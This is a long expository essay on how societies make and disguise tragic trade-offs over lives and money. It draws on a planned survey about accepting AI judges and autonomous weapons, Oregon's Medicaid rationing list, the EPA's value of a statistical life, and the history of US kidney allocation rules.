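*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), an experiment registered in May 2026, could separate several of these explanations. The researchers planned to question 1,500 Americans by the end of that month but do not seem to have published any results yet. Each participant considers either autonomous weapons or AI judges. In half of the cases the AI acts alone, and in the other half a human authorises its decisions or can override them.

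Participants first choose between the existing human system and an AI system that performs equally well. Chan and Kurtis then tell them that the AI is 1% better, and raise the figure to 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Those who still refuse the AI see improvements of up to 100%. A person's "switching point" is the smallest improvement they accept, and those who accept none are "never-switchers". Chan and Kurtis test three kinds of improvement separately, which for judges are public safety, equal treatment of different groups, and cost. Participants later say how much worse the AI could be on one of these in return for doing better on another.

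Separating cost from safety and fairness resolves the main ambiguity in Friis and Riley's survey. If people treat using an AI judge to save money as a taboo trade-off, more of them should refuse every saving than refuse every gain in safety or fairness. Comparing the two forms of control is equally useful. If far fewer people are never-switchers when a human can override the AI than when no human can, then many of the never-switchers in the second case were objecting to the absence of a human, which a law can remedy.

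Chan and Kurtis also ask how much participants trust the courts or the army, the federal government and technology companies, and whether the decision involves values that nobody should ever compromise. If most participants who never switch distrust the institutions but do not think such values are at stake, distrust will be the better explanation. Chan and Kurtis do not appear to plan to ask whether participants believed the stated improvements, so disbelief will be harder to rule out.

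Bartels and Medin's work suggests that the rising series of percentages may itself encourage people to switch, so people who never switch are more convincing as absolute opponents. But their number is still only an upper limit on the share of absolute opponents, as with kidney payments.

At the end of the experiment, participants choose what happens to a real donation of $100, which Chan and Kurtis have set aside for an organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in question, such as Stop Killer Robots. Participants can earn a bonus of 75 cents for leaving the donation unchanged or 50 cents for a small change, but they get no bonus for doubling or cancelling it. Only one participant's choice, drawn at random, takes effect. Someone who opposes that use of AI can therefore send the campaign another $100 by giving up 75 cents, and will almost certainly not lose even that. The choice should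 show which side a person is on, but not how much they would sacrifice for it.

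## Tragic choices and the ways institutions hide them

A health minister with a fixed budget cannot refuse every trade-off, as people answering a survey can. If there are more patients than life-saving machines, some patients will die whatever the minister believes about the value of life. Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt's *Tragic Choices* (1978), the classic study of such decisions, draws mostly on medicine and partly on military service. Its definition of a tragic choice includes choosing between a patient and a budget, which psychologists would call a taboo trade-off. Calabresi and Bobbitt argue that no way of making these choices can honour every value at stake, so societies tend to use methods that hide the conflict.

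### Two decisions instead of one

Calabresi and Bobbitt divide each allocation into a first-order determination of how much of a scarce good there will be and a second-order determination of who gets it. Suppose 100 people a year develop a fatal disease, a machine could keep each of them alive, and the government pays for 60 machines. Deciding to fund 60 machines is the first-order determination, and choosing the 60 patients who get them is the second-order one.

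The minister who sets the budget never meets a patient, and can truthfully say that the government turned nobody in particular away. The doctors who choose the patients can also truthfully say that they used every machine they had. Forty people still die, but each death looks like the result of a shortage rather than a refusal, so the public can go on believing that their society would never let someone die to save money. Splitting the decision also lets people honour a different value at each stage, such as thrift in setting the budget and equality in choosing the patients.

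This belief lasts only as long as people take the shortage for granted. Once somebody points out that the government could have bought another 40 machines, the shortage looks like a choice again. Some first-order determinations escape notice for decades. Hackney (2014) retells Calabresi's story of an evil deity who offers a society a gift that would make life more enjoyable. In return, 1,000 people picked at random will die horribly each year. The offer sounds monstrous, yet cars kill far more people than that. Every decision about speed limits and crash barriers affects the number of road deaths, but no electorate ever voted on how many are acceptable.

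Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit use the similar term "second-order decisions" for the strategies people adopt in advance to make later decisions easier, such as following a rule, delegating or tossing a coin. If a hospital decides to allocate its machines by lottery, that is a second-order decision in their sense, whereas Calabresi and Bobbitt's second-order determination is the selection of the patients who get the machines.

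### Four ways to choose

The hospital could sell places on the machines. No official would have to refuse anybody, and buyers would show how much they wanted a place by what they gave up for it. But the rich would outbid the poor, and everyone could see that a life had a price. Calabresi and Bobbitt therefore also considered markets that cancel out differences in wealth. If a place cost a tenth of the buyer's yearly income, someone earning $30,000 would pay $3,000 and someone earning $300,000 would pay $30,000. That is fairer, but people would still be buying their lives, and the government would have to judge whether the two payments were equal sacrifices.

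Alternatively, a legislature or agency can publish its criteria and answer for them to voters. This is honest and lets people challenge the criteria, but it forces the government to say whose claim is weaker. Fleck points out in *Just Health Care Rationing* (1992) that a government has a duty to protect its citizens equally. If it denies one of them life-saving care, it in effect tells that person that somebody else's needs count for more. Criteria that sound neutral don't avoid the problem, because an agency that favours the patients who will live longest disadvantages old people and many disabled people.

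A lottery avoids ranking patients. Perry and Zarsky, in *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era* (2022), note that it lets doctors avoid feeling guilty, though it also leaves no room for patients' personal stories. It can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a treatment would give one patient a 90% chance of survival and another a 50% chance, and both would die without it. Over ten such pairs, always treating the patient with the better chance would save nine people on average, while drawing lots would save seven. Perry and Zarsky would treat the patient with the better chance. They consider lotteries only for patients with similar prospects, and even then often prefer a queue.

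Lotteries don't remove human choice either. In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) stresses that somebody must decide to hold a lottery. Somebody must also decide who may enter. According to *One and done?*, an article about patients who need a second transplant, drawing lots merely hides a hard choice unless people agree that all entrants are equally deserving.

Elster thinks that people use lotteries too rarely, because they hate to admit that they have run out of reasons and prefer what he calls "the rituals of reason". A committee that argues for hours over two nearly identical patients may be performing such a ritual. Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025) suggest in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs* that health officials consider a lottery when they cannot decide which drugs for rare diseases to fund.

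The remaining method is custom, which in medicine usually means leaving the choice to doctors. *The prostitute, the playboy, and the poet* (Annas, 1985) lists it alongside the market, the committee and the lottery as a way to allocate transplants. Nobody states a rule that could cause offense, and doctors can change their practice gradually as opinions shift. But outsiders cannot check what the doctors are doing. A doctor who thinks homeless people make poor patients may never have to defend that view, and a patient may never learn that a treatment existed.

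### Juries, mixtures and cycles

Because each method violates some value, Calabresi and Bobbitt expected societies to combine them. One of their examples is the jury, whose members apply their community's values to a particular case, give no reasons and then disband. They call such a body "aresponsible", meaning that it answers to nobody for its decisions. Because jurors don't explain their verdicts, nobody can extract from one a general rule about whose life matters more. It is also hard to tell whether two juries treated similar people differently, or whether one of them was prejudiced.

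Officials can also weight a lottery. In Georgia's land lottery of 1832, as Elster reports, most citizens had one chance to win, while orphans, heads of families and veterans of the Revolutionary War had two. This combined equal treatment with a judgement about need and merit, and no loser could tell whether they had lost because of that judgement or bad luck. The land belonged to the Cherokee, so the draw also shows how a fair-looking second-order determination (who gets the land) can distract people from the first-order one (whether to give it away).

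Mixing the methods only postpones the problem. Calabresi and Bobbitt's best-known thesis is that societies cycle through the methods, abandoning each one as people see which values it sacrifices. People might accept a market until they see the poor dying, and then a committee until they learn how it ranks patients. They might then try a lottery, until a patient whom almost anyone would have saved loses the draw. Each reform restores one neglected value but neglects another, which people take time to notice. The United States made one such change when it replaced the discretion of local draft boards with a lottery.

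In its 1978 review of *Tragic Choices*, Kirkus Reviews complained that Calabresi had no theory for resolving the tensions he described and should have asked whether a society ought to reject technologies that create new scarcities and so deepen inequality. Calabresi and Bobbitt's cycle explains why reforms so often disappoint people, but they did not predict how long a phase would last or which method would follow, so almost any history of reform fits it.

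### How officials deflect anger

Calabresi and Bobbitt wrote mainly about institutions. Fiske and Tetlock describe what individual officials do when their job requires a trade-off that would outrage the public:

- They conceal it. Most people have never heard of the committees that decide how much to spend on making roads or workplaces safer, and the committees' brief public statements rarely reveal how they weigh one value against another.
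- They obscure it with an appeal to values that everyone shares. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a spokesman for the federal workplace-safety agency insisting that it "would never put a price tag on life".
- They pass the decision to someone else, such as a commission, a court or, more recently, the designers of an algorithm.
- They put it off.

A case that Fleck describes shows how an official can obscure a trade-off without saying anything false. Michael, born in 1984 to uninsured teenage parents, had a fatal bowel disease and could survive only on intravenous feeding in intensive care. After six months his care had cost the hospital $250,000, and the total could reach $1 million. An administrator warned that the hospital, the only one in town that treated the poor for free, would have to turn them away from its emergency room unless they were in mortal danger. The state offered to move Michael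 to a nursing home but would not pay for the feeding there. The move would have been recorded as a transfer, but he would have died within two weeks.

Fiske and Tetlock also describe an experiment on delay and buck-passing that Tetlock and Richard Boettger published in 1994. Participants played Food and Drug Administration officials who had to rule on a drug for blood clots. Depending on the version, the drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people, its side effects would kill none, 100 or 300, and it was already on sale or banned. Some participants decided anonymously, while others expected to have to justify their decision publicly.

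The publicly accountable participants became much keener to wait when deciding whether to allow a banned drug that would kill some people and save more. Many wanted to delay for a year, the longest time allowed, although the researchers had told them there was almost no chance of finding a safer drug by then. Participants eagerly referred the decision to a fictitious "Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis" when given that option instead.

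These participants were role-playing, and they were weighing lives against lives, which is a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one. If people avoid responsibility even for a decision that would save more lives than it would take, they would probably try harder to avoid responsibility for one that saves money by letting more people die. The result also casts doubt on the idea that accountability alone will produce better decisions, because here it led to delay.

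Opposition politicians have the reverse incentive, because they don't have to allocate anything and can accuse the government of trading blood for money. Fiske and Tetlock expect them to hold back only if they recently governed or hope to do so soon, since they would then face the same choices. Parties that alternate in power may therefore tacitly agree to leave such trade-offs to regulators, judges and special commissions. For example, the US Congress created a commission to pick which military bases to close, so that no member had to vote to close a particular one.

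### Oregon publishes its list

Oregon did nearly the opposite in 1987, when its legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor, to fund basic care for more people. That December Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, died while his family tried to raise $100,000 for a bone-marrow transplant. The legislators had made a first-order determination about a budget, but the public now saw it affect a dying child.

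John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who presided over the state senate, responded with a plan to ration openly. Medicaid would cover everyone below the poverty line, but only for treatments high enough on a published list. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to fund. Legislators could not change the order, so they could not quietly add or drop individual treatments.

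The commission's draft of 1990 ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by the formula

cost ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts),

with the lowest results at the top. The physician David Hadorn published some of the figures in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991. They included a dental cap and surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill:

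dental cap: $38 ÷ (0.08 × 4 years) ≈ $119

surgery: $4,015 ÷ (0.71 × 48 years) ≈ $118

With unrounded figures, the dental cap ranked one place above the surgery. The arithmetic was sound, since one operation cost as much as about 105 caps. But the ranking implied that enough capped teeth were worth a woman's life, the kind of exchange that people who hold life sacred reject.

After public ridicule, the commission gave up the formula. It sorted treatments into 17 categories, put care that prevents death near the top, and moved individual items by hand. In 1992 the federal government still refused permission, because the quality-of-life scores came partly from a telephone survey and might undervalue the lives of disabled people. Oregon revised the list again and began using it in 1994.

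The political scientists Lawrence Jacobs, Theodore Marmor and Jonathan Oberlander (1999) later found that the plan had hardly rationed anything. More than 100,000 additional people gained coverage, but by the state's own estimate the list saved only about 2% of the programme's costs in its first five years. The three argued that the more openly a government rations care, the harder it becomes to withhold any. Legislators found extra money, partly from a tobacco tax, to avoid moving the line far up the list.

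Someone who wanted to control costs would call this a failure, but publishing the scores also let disabled people object to them, and making the line visible pushed politicians to fund more care. Oregon's openness had an obvious limit, however. The list applied to the poor, while most of the people who drew it up had other insurance, and few Medicaid patients attended the public meetings.

### Older people at a discount

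The value of a statistical life causes similar trouble for federal agencies because they publish it. In the early 2000s the EPA used $6.1 million. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* traces that figure to studies in which American workers earned about $61 more a year for accepting an extra 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Critics such as Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling considered any such figure arbitrary and offensive, but most people paid no attention until the agency used more than one figure at once.

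In 2002 the EPA estimated the benefits of a bill to reduce air pollution. Its main estimate valued every life equally, but an alternative valued the lives of people under 70 at $3.7 million each and those of people 70 or over at $2.3 million. Opponents called the 37% difference the "senior death discount", and older people protested at the agency's public meetings. In May 2003 the EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that the agency would stop using the adjustment, and the White House budget office told other agencies to avoid it.

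The discount had a rationale, since older people have fewer years to lose and the 37% came from a British survey about what people of different ages would pay for safety. But a single value for everyone lets officials put a price on risk without ranking citizens, and with two values they could no longer avoid it. Viscusi (2021), in *Efficient Ethical Principles for Making Fatal Choices*, notes that agencies generally use an average for the whole population even when a rule mainly protects one group. This keeps everyone formally equal, but it also means that giving 1,000 frail people a few more months counts as much as saving 1,000 children.

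The next uproar came in 2008, when the Associated Press reported that the EPA had lowered its figure to $6.9 million per life, from $7.8 million five years earlier. A rule that cost $730 million and prevented 100 deaths would have been worth its cost at the old figure but not the new one. Senator Barbara Boxer proposed a bill to stop the agency from lowering the value.

Two years later, the EPA proposed taking the word "life" out of the measure's name. This was partly an attempt at disguise, but the new name would also have been more accurate. The agency's guide still uses the old name.

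The EPA's January 2026 decision to stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of cleaner air hides more than a new name could. In 2003 and 2008, people could object because they had two numbers to compare. Now, whatever the agency's motive, the public can't compare the value of the lives saved with the cost to industry, or notice if officials start to give those lives less weight.

### Is disguise defensible?

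Societies cannot avoid trade-offs in their budgets as a whole, but they can often avoid them in a particular shortage. This weakens the argument for hiding such trade-offs, which starts from the claim that they are unavoidable. After the press exposed a Seattle committee that chose which kidney patients would get dialysis, Congress eventually agreed to pay for nearly everyone who needed it. If the committee's role had been better hidden, people might not have seen that they had this option.

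Defenders of disguise also argue that it preserves the sacred value. Calabresi and Bobbitt took this argument seriously because open refusals to save lives could undermine institutions that depend on the idea that life is beyond price. However, the experiments on moral cleansing suggest that seeing a value under threat makes people want to defend it, at least briefly. Oregon's public list, which led to more care, fits this pattern. Neither the experiments nor Oregon's experience shows what happens after decades of exposure, when people may have grown used to the trade-off.

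The argument from suffering is more persuasive. In the example of the 60 machines, the family of the patient the doctors ranked 61st will probably grieve less bitterly if they think nobody could have done anything. The doctors also feel less guilt. But the family's comfort depends on a false belief, and while the patient was still alive, that belief kept them from appealing, raising money or trying another hospital.

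When institutions disguise tragic choices, the public loses control over them, because people cannot vote against a policy they don't know about. Fleck argues that citizens should set the limits of health care through informed public discussion, and that experts should decide only where citizens have given them that authority. He points out that hidden rationing already kills people. Uninsured poor Americans had a 10% to 15% higher death rate from cancer because they could not afford early care. Few people saw this as an injustice, because the victims were anonymous.

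Disguising a choice can also hide bias. Hackney describes another of Calabresi's hypothetical cases, in which a legislature forbids car insurers to charge people more because of their race. The insurers turn to proxies for race, such as whether a driver plays a certain kind of music loudly, and end up charging much the same people more. The public feels better, but the drivers who pay more suspect that others are using them as scapegoats. Calabresi thought that a society is easily pushed "into subterfuge and wishful thinking" when it is partly responsible for a problem and doesn't want to admit that the problem exists.

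If an institution tries to hide a trade-off and fails, people learn about the deception as well as the trade-off. Lecture notes from the University of Western Ontario record the hostile reaction when the Seattle committee's middle-class prejudices became public. One member had voted against a prostitute and a playboy. Such cases are weak evidence of how often concealment fails, though, because nobody hears about the trade-offs that stay hidden.

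Officials can be candid without putting a price on anyone's life. Keating (2019) objects to the common assumption that people must either forbid every trade-off that puts lives at risk or treat risk in purely economic terms. Oregon tried something in between with its later lists, which ranked treatments openly without relying on a cost formula.

Calabresi returned to the subject in *The Future of Law and Economics* (2016). According to a Cato Institute review, he uses the term "moral costs" for the offence and pain people feel when they see somebody price a life, or see a vital good go to whoever can pay. He wants economists to count these costs alongside money and time. According to the New York Review of Books, he complains that Chicago School economists overlook values such as equality. Government orders can also have moral costs, because people don't want officials to tell them too plainly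 that "some lives, in some circumstances, are not worth saving".

Calabresi's main example is tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. When courts make companies pay for the deaths they cause, they put a price on safety, but indirectly and usually after someone has died. Lawsuits are an expensive way to do this, but he thinks the expense can be worthwhile because an open price list for lives would hurt people more.

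This is the best argument for disguise, but it justifies less than it seems to. Trials and damages are mostly public, so anyone who wants to know how tort law prices lives can find out. The law spares people a painful sight without deceiving them. A lottery does the same, and it still works after officials have fully explained it. The plan to move Michael to a nursing home would have failed if it had been explained honestly, and so would a committee that secretly marked down prostitutes. This suggests that officials should be allowed to make a trade-off less conspicuous, but not to use a method that depends on the public never finding out how it works.

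The moral distress that a trade-off causes is also very hard to measure. An agency that wanted to keep a trade-off secret would have to estimate how much distress the secrecy prevents, but it could hardly ask the public without revealing the secret. The estimate would therefore come from the officials whom the public would blame if it found out about the trade-off.

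## Organ allocation

Calabresi and Bobbitt expected societies to try one method of making tragic choices, drop it once people saw what it sacrificed, and try another. The history of kidney treatment in the United States fits that pattern unusually well. Since the early 1960s, Americans have had a committee choose patients, then spent enough money to avoid choosing, and then written a national formula for allocating kidneys, which they are still revising.

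### The Seattle committee

Dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, could at first keep people with kidney failure alive for only about a month, because every session needed a new place to insert the needle. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, solved this with a Teflon tube that could stay in the patient's arm. But he had only four machines, and many more patients were dying. In *Databite No. 140*, a talk on the history of kidney allocation, David Robinson explains that Scribner saw the choice between patients as an ethical question that doctors had no special authority to answer.

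A medical panel decided only which patients could benefit from dialysis. A committee of seven citizens then chose among those patients, with no rules to follow. According to The New York Review of Books, the committee's first members were a lawyer, a minister, a housewife, a labour leader, a state official, a banker and a surgeon.

In 1962 the journalist Shana Alexander described the committee's meetings, which she had attended, in *Life* magazine. The members preferred married men with children to single people and childless couples, and people with jobs to the unemployed. They also favoured churchgoers and community volunteers, and ruled out patients with a criminal record or a mental disability. Many readers were revolted. A law review article asked whether going to jail in the South as a civil rights worker counted as public service, and called the Pacific Northwest "no place for a Henry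 David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Later reporting suggested that the committee had also favoured white applicants, according to *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022), a blog post with extracts from an article by Robinson. The committee lasted only a few years.

Critics objected to the committee's lack of clear rules and to the kinds of patients it preferred. Unlike a jury, the committee decided more than one case, and it let a reporter into the room, so outsiders could see what kind of person it thought worth saving. Robinson still admires the committee's honesty, because the doctors could have presented the same preferences as medical judgement.

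### Paying for everyone

Two senators used the Seattle story to argue that nobody should have to make such choices. Vance Hartke of Indiana pointed out that Americans spent tens of billions of dollars on goods such as "cosmetics to make us look pleasing". Henry Jackson of Washington thought it was a tragedy that such a rich country decided who would live and who would die. The committee had faced a tragic trade-off between one patient and another, but the senators presented Congress with a taboo trade-off between patients' lives and consumer spending, which made it shameful to refuse the money.

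In Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson describes how patients made their case by wheeling a dialysis machine into a congressional hearing, where a woman connected her husband to it. He arrived lethargic and revived over several hours in front of the legislators. Congress passed the law in 1972, and since 1973 the federal government has paid for dialysis for nearly everyone who needs it.

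This ended the need to choose between dialysis patients, but the cost kept growing. By the early 1990s the programme cost $3 billion a year for 150,000 patients, or $20,000 each. Kidney failure now costs taxpayers $52 billion a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026). In books discussed in The New York Review of Books, three bioethicists concluded that the country could not and should not do the same for other diseases.

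Money also couldn't solve the next shortage, which was of donated kidneys. In the early 1980s a new drug, cyclosporine, stopped patients' immune systems from attacking a stranger's kidney, so a single donated kidney could suit thousands of people. A transplant frees a patient from about 12 hours of dialysis a week and usually prolongs their life. But kidneys couldn't be manufactured, and Congress had banned paying donors for them.

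### Medical criteria

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 called for a national system to match organs with patients "through the use of computers and in accordance with established medical criteria". The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules, and for decades a non-profit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the network under a government contract.

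Medical criteria can show who would benefit from a kidney, but not which of those people should get it. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, argue that no medical criterion for allocation is free of values. Robinson calls the resulting scores a "moral anesthetic", because saying that a patient had a lower score hurts less than saying that somebody else's life came first. He thinks this is sometimes useful, since somebody has to decide anyway.

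The early formulas for allocating kidneys show that a score can hide choices about fairness. Veatch (1991) calculates in *Equality, Justice, and Rightness in Allocating Health Care* that the first formula gave a quarter of its points (12 of 48) for a close tissue match, which makes a transplant more likely to succeed. The rest went to factors such as urgency and time on the list, which gave patients a fairer chance. Doctors complained that this wasted kidneys, and a revision raised the share of points for medical benefit to about two-thirds. Black and Hispanic patients more often had tissue types that were hard to match, so awarding points for a match put them at a disadvantage even though the formula never mentioned race. Veatch, who helped set policy for the Washington region, voted for a different formula.

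As anti-rejection drugs improved, the OPTN reduced the points for matching, and waiting time became the main criterion. Persad and colleagues object that a queue favours people who are rich, well informed and well connected. Patients may register in several regions if they can afford the medical tests and the travel, as Steve Jobs did when he went to Tennessee for a transplant. Waiting time also counted only from the date a patient joined the list, so people with poor access to doctors got no credit for the months or years they had already spent on dialysis.

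The queue also did not account for how long a kidney would last. Eidelson notes in *Kidney allocation and the limits of the Age Discrimination Act* that some recipients were so old or ill that they gained only a few years, while younger people outlived kidneys from older donors and rejoined the queue for another.

### Life years against waiting time

In 2004 the OPTN's board asked for a study of a formula based on how much longer a transplant would let each patient live. The OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) calls this measure "life years from transplant" (LYFT). It is a patient's expected survival with a particular kidney minus their expected survival on dialysis.

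Suppose that Ana is 30 and has been on dialysis for two years, while Ben is 60 and has been on it for six. A kidney from a healthy 25-year-old would let Ana live another 36 years, compared with 18 on dialysis. Ben would live another 15 years with the kidney and 8 without it. Their LYFT scores are

Ana: 36 − 18 = 18 years

Ben: 15 − 8 = 7 years

so Ana gets the kidney. If patients instead earn one point per year of waiting, Ben leads by 6 points to 2. The 2008 version would have combined LYFT with time on dialysis, which would have narrowed Ana's lead.

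The OPTN held a public meeting on LYFT in Dallas in 2007. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told the audience that the rule would penalise him for looking after himself. If he had let his kidneys fail at 30, he would have been near the front of the waiting list. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

A separate organisation that analyses transplant data then simulated the rule and found that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. Robinson says the proposal failed because this result was so clear. He adds that kidney failure is three or four times as common among African Americans as among white Americans, partly because of poorer access to care, so a rule that favoured the healthiest patients would have punished people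 for the neglect they had suffered.

OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* instead attributes the rejection to complexity: a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals could not keep the right people ready for surgery. Both reasons may have mattered, but complexity is easier to give in an official document because it doesn't require anyone to say how many years of a younger patient's life an older patient's chance at a kidney is worth.

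### From 20/80 to the rule of 2014

The committee's next plan, often called 20/80, reserved the best 20% of kidneys for the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. For the other 80% of kidneys, patients within 15 years of the donor's age had priority. Everybody would have about the same chance of getting a kidney as before, and only the kind of kidney would change. Some opponents wrongly believed that the plan would exclude patients above a certain age. In August 2011 the committee heard a more serious objection, that age matching might break the federal law against age discrimination. After consulting lawyers, it dropped age matching.

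The rule that took effect in December 2014 keeps the priority for the top 20% and allocates most other kidneys mainly by waiting time, which now starts with dialysis. Children, people who once donated a kidney and patients whose immune systems reject most kidneys get extra priority. Here is how each rule would choose between Ana and Ben, if Ana is in the top 20% of patients and would gain more years than Ben from any of three kidneys:

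| Rule | Top-quality kidney, donor aged 25 | Ordinary kidney, donor aged 40 | Ordinary kidney, donor aged 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting time | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| LYFT | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| 20/80 | Ana | Ana | Ben |
| Rule of 2014 | Ana | Ben | Ben |

The formula still uses age, along with diabetes, earlier transplants and time on dialysis, to determine whether a patient is in the top 20%. The lawyers had objected to age as a hard boundary, and it met less opposition as part of a score.

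Figures from UNOS (2013) show what the compromise cost in simulations:

| Rule | Extra years of life from one year's kidneys | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus priority for the top 20% | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Priority for the top 20% (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

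By choosing the last rule over LYFT, the OPTN gave up about 17,400 expected years of life annually, two-thirds of the possible gain, so that people over 50 would still get about half of the kidneys. It would face even more resistance to LYFT today because kidney candidates are older. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* reports that people aged 55 or older made up 33% of candidates in 1999 and 55% in 2021.

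The new way of counting waiting time helped patients who had joined the list late. Robinson reports that the racial gap in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014.

### The Holman lawsuit

In November 2017 Miriam Holman, who needed a lung, sued over the geographic zones used to allocate organs, which the kidney debate had barely addressed. Patients in a donor's zone usually had first claim on the organs. Holman was in New York City, so a lung from a nearby donor in New Jersey could go to someone farther away who lived in the donor's zone. Within days, under pressure from the courts, the OPTN replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital.

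In early 2020, the OPTN also dropped the zones for hearts and livers. HHS, the federal health department, refused to delay the change for kidneys, and circles with a radius of 250 nautical miles replaced the kidney zones in March 2021.

Robinson read thousands of pages on the kidney reform and found hardly any discussion of geography. Yet of the factors that should not affect a patient's chance of getting a kidney, the patient's geographic zone mattered most, and median waits in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. He concludes that debate about an algorithm can draw attention away from the assumptions built into it.

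The planners did know, however, that access was unequal by location, which the OPTN listed as a flaw of the old system in both 2008 and 2012. The American Society of Transplantation's *Time for a Change* praised the 2014 rule partly because later reforms could build on it to reduce that inequality. The committee had also simulated LYFT with national sharing, which gained over 8,000 more years of life than LYFT alone. That extra gain was nearly as large as the total gain from the reform it finally adopted. But hospitals and regions were used to keeping local organs, and national sharing met wide opposition. Opponents had many chances to preserve the boundaries during ten years of consultation, whereas Holman only had to persuade a court that they were arbitrary.

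### Kidneys that skip the list

Many kidneys now bypass the published formula. About 55 non-profit procurement organisations arrange donations and are supposed to offer each kidney to patients in the order the computer gives. An organisation that fears a kidney will spoil can skip ahead to a hospital that is likely to accept it, and the hospital can then give it to any of its patients. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) counted 328 such transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors that year.

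Skipping patients on the waiting list is easy to defend if the kidney would otherwise be thrown away. To see whether that was the usual reason, Yu and colleagues examined 4,313 donors who had one kidney allocated in the normal order and the other out of sequence. Because both kidneys came from the same donor, differences in donor quality could not explain why only one was allocated out of sequence. Recipients of the out-of-sequence kidneys had spent a median of 2.7 years on dialysis, compared with 4.7 years for the other recipients, excluding patients who had a transplant before needing dialysis. Recipients of the out-of-sequence kidneys were also more likely to have private insurance (29% versus 23%) and less likely to be Black (32% versus 40%).

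For these pairs, the organisations also began skipping people on the list much sooner, at a median of 393rd place in 2020 and 28th in 2024. Patients and kidneys did about equally well after either kind of transplant. The study includes only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot show how many would have gone to waste without the practice. But it does show that professionals are again making some of the choices the formula was meant to settle, and that this has favoured people who were already better off.

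Earlier reforms probably contributed to the rise in skipping. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* notes that the circles introduced in 2021 made allocation more complicated and some kidneys slower to place. The circles can't be the whole explanation, because skipping began to rise in 2019. Regulators had also begun to judge procurement organisations by how many of their organs reached a patient.

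In August 2025 the government and the OPTN moved to restrain out-of-sequence allocation with common definitions and public reporting. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) found that the out-of-sequence share fell from 20.2% in the year to October 2024 to 16.8% in the following year. The study could not separate the effect of these measures from that of an October 2024 reform, which removed the donor's race from the score for kidney quality. Although the old formula was public, it had marked down kidneys from Black donors for ten years. After the change, their share of the top-quality category rose from 6.9% to 16.9%.

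### Donors take fright

The public reacted much more strongly to reports about how organisations obtain organs. Federal officials allege that in 2021 the predecessor of Network for Hope, a procurement organisation in Kentucky, pressed a hospital to continue with plans to retrieve a man's organs although he seemed to be waking from a drug overdose. He survived. A federal review found worrying features in nearly 30% of 351 planned donations that were never completed.

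Many people took their names off donor registries after such stories. For a week after the Kentucky case first made headlines, an average of 170 people a day left the national registry, ten times as many as in the same week of 2023, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. After further reports in July 2025, more than 5,400 people left California's registry within weeks, and more than 6,000 left the Texas registry that month. Arizona had its highest monthly total on record, over 2,500. The state figures come from the Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists*.

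These losses are small relative to registries that hold millions of names, but fewer people may also be joining. New registrations in Kentucky fell 14%, from 87,238 in 2024 to 75,242 in 2025, according to Donate Life Kentucky's *Legislative Oversight And Investigations Committee Meeting Request* (2026). They averaged about 3,400 a month in January and February 2026, just over half the 2025 monthly average.

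The effect on patients has been modest so far. Transplants of all organs reached a record of just over 49,000 in 2025, but the number of deceased donors fell for the first time in over a decade, and surgeons performed 116 fewer kidney transplants than in 2024, out of about 28,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Public mistrust linked to drop in deceased donor organ donations* (2026) reports that the Kidney Transplant Collaborative, a non-profit that campaigns for more living donors, blames the scandal. Nobody knows how much of the drop in donors was due to fear.

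ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026) reports that the government began to shut down Network for Hope in August 2026, and that the group denies breaking the rules and plans to appeal. Less than three months later, Stein (2026) reported in *Are you an organ donor?* that transplant teams are now allowed to raise donation with families who have not yet decided whether to continue life support. The rules used to forbid this, and the change could revive the alarm.

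Nobody seems to have recorded a similar exodus of donors over kidneys given out of waiting-list order, although that practice affects thousands of patients a year. People who react this way may be defending the value they feel is most at risk. When a kidney is given out of order, one patient loses a place to another, which is a tragic trade-off. But a patient whose doctors see them as a source of organs is being treated as a means to an end, and registered donors can imagine being that patient.

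### Acquiescence

Robinson describes the outcome of the long debate over the formula as "earned, mutual acquiescence" and does not claim it was consensus. In his account, the participants argued for years, changed their minds along the way, and were eventually worn down enough to accept a compromise they had helped to make. Public simulations gave them a common set of facts. The priority for the top 20%, their compromise on age, was still in force in 2025.

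But the people who acquiesced were a small group. Patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the OPTN's board, but most Americans have never heard of it. Robinson points out that people with time to attend meetings tend to have good access to care. The formula also ranks only patients whom a hospital has put on the list, and many who could benefit are never added.

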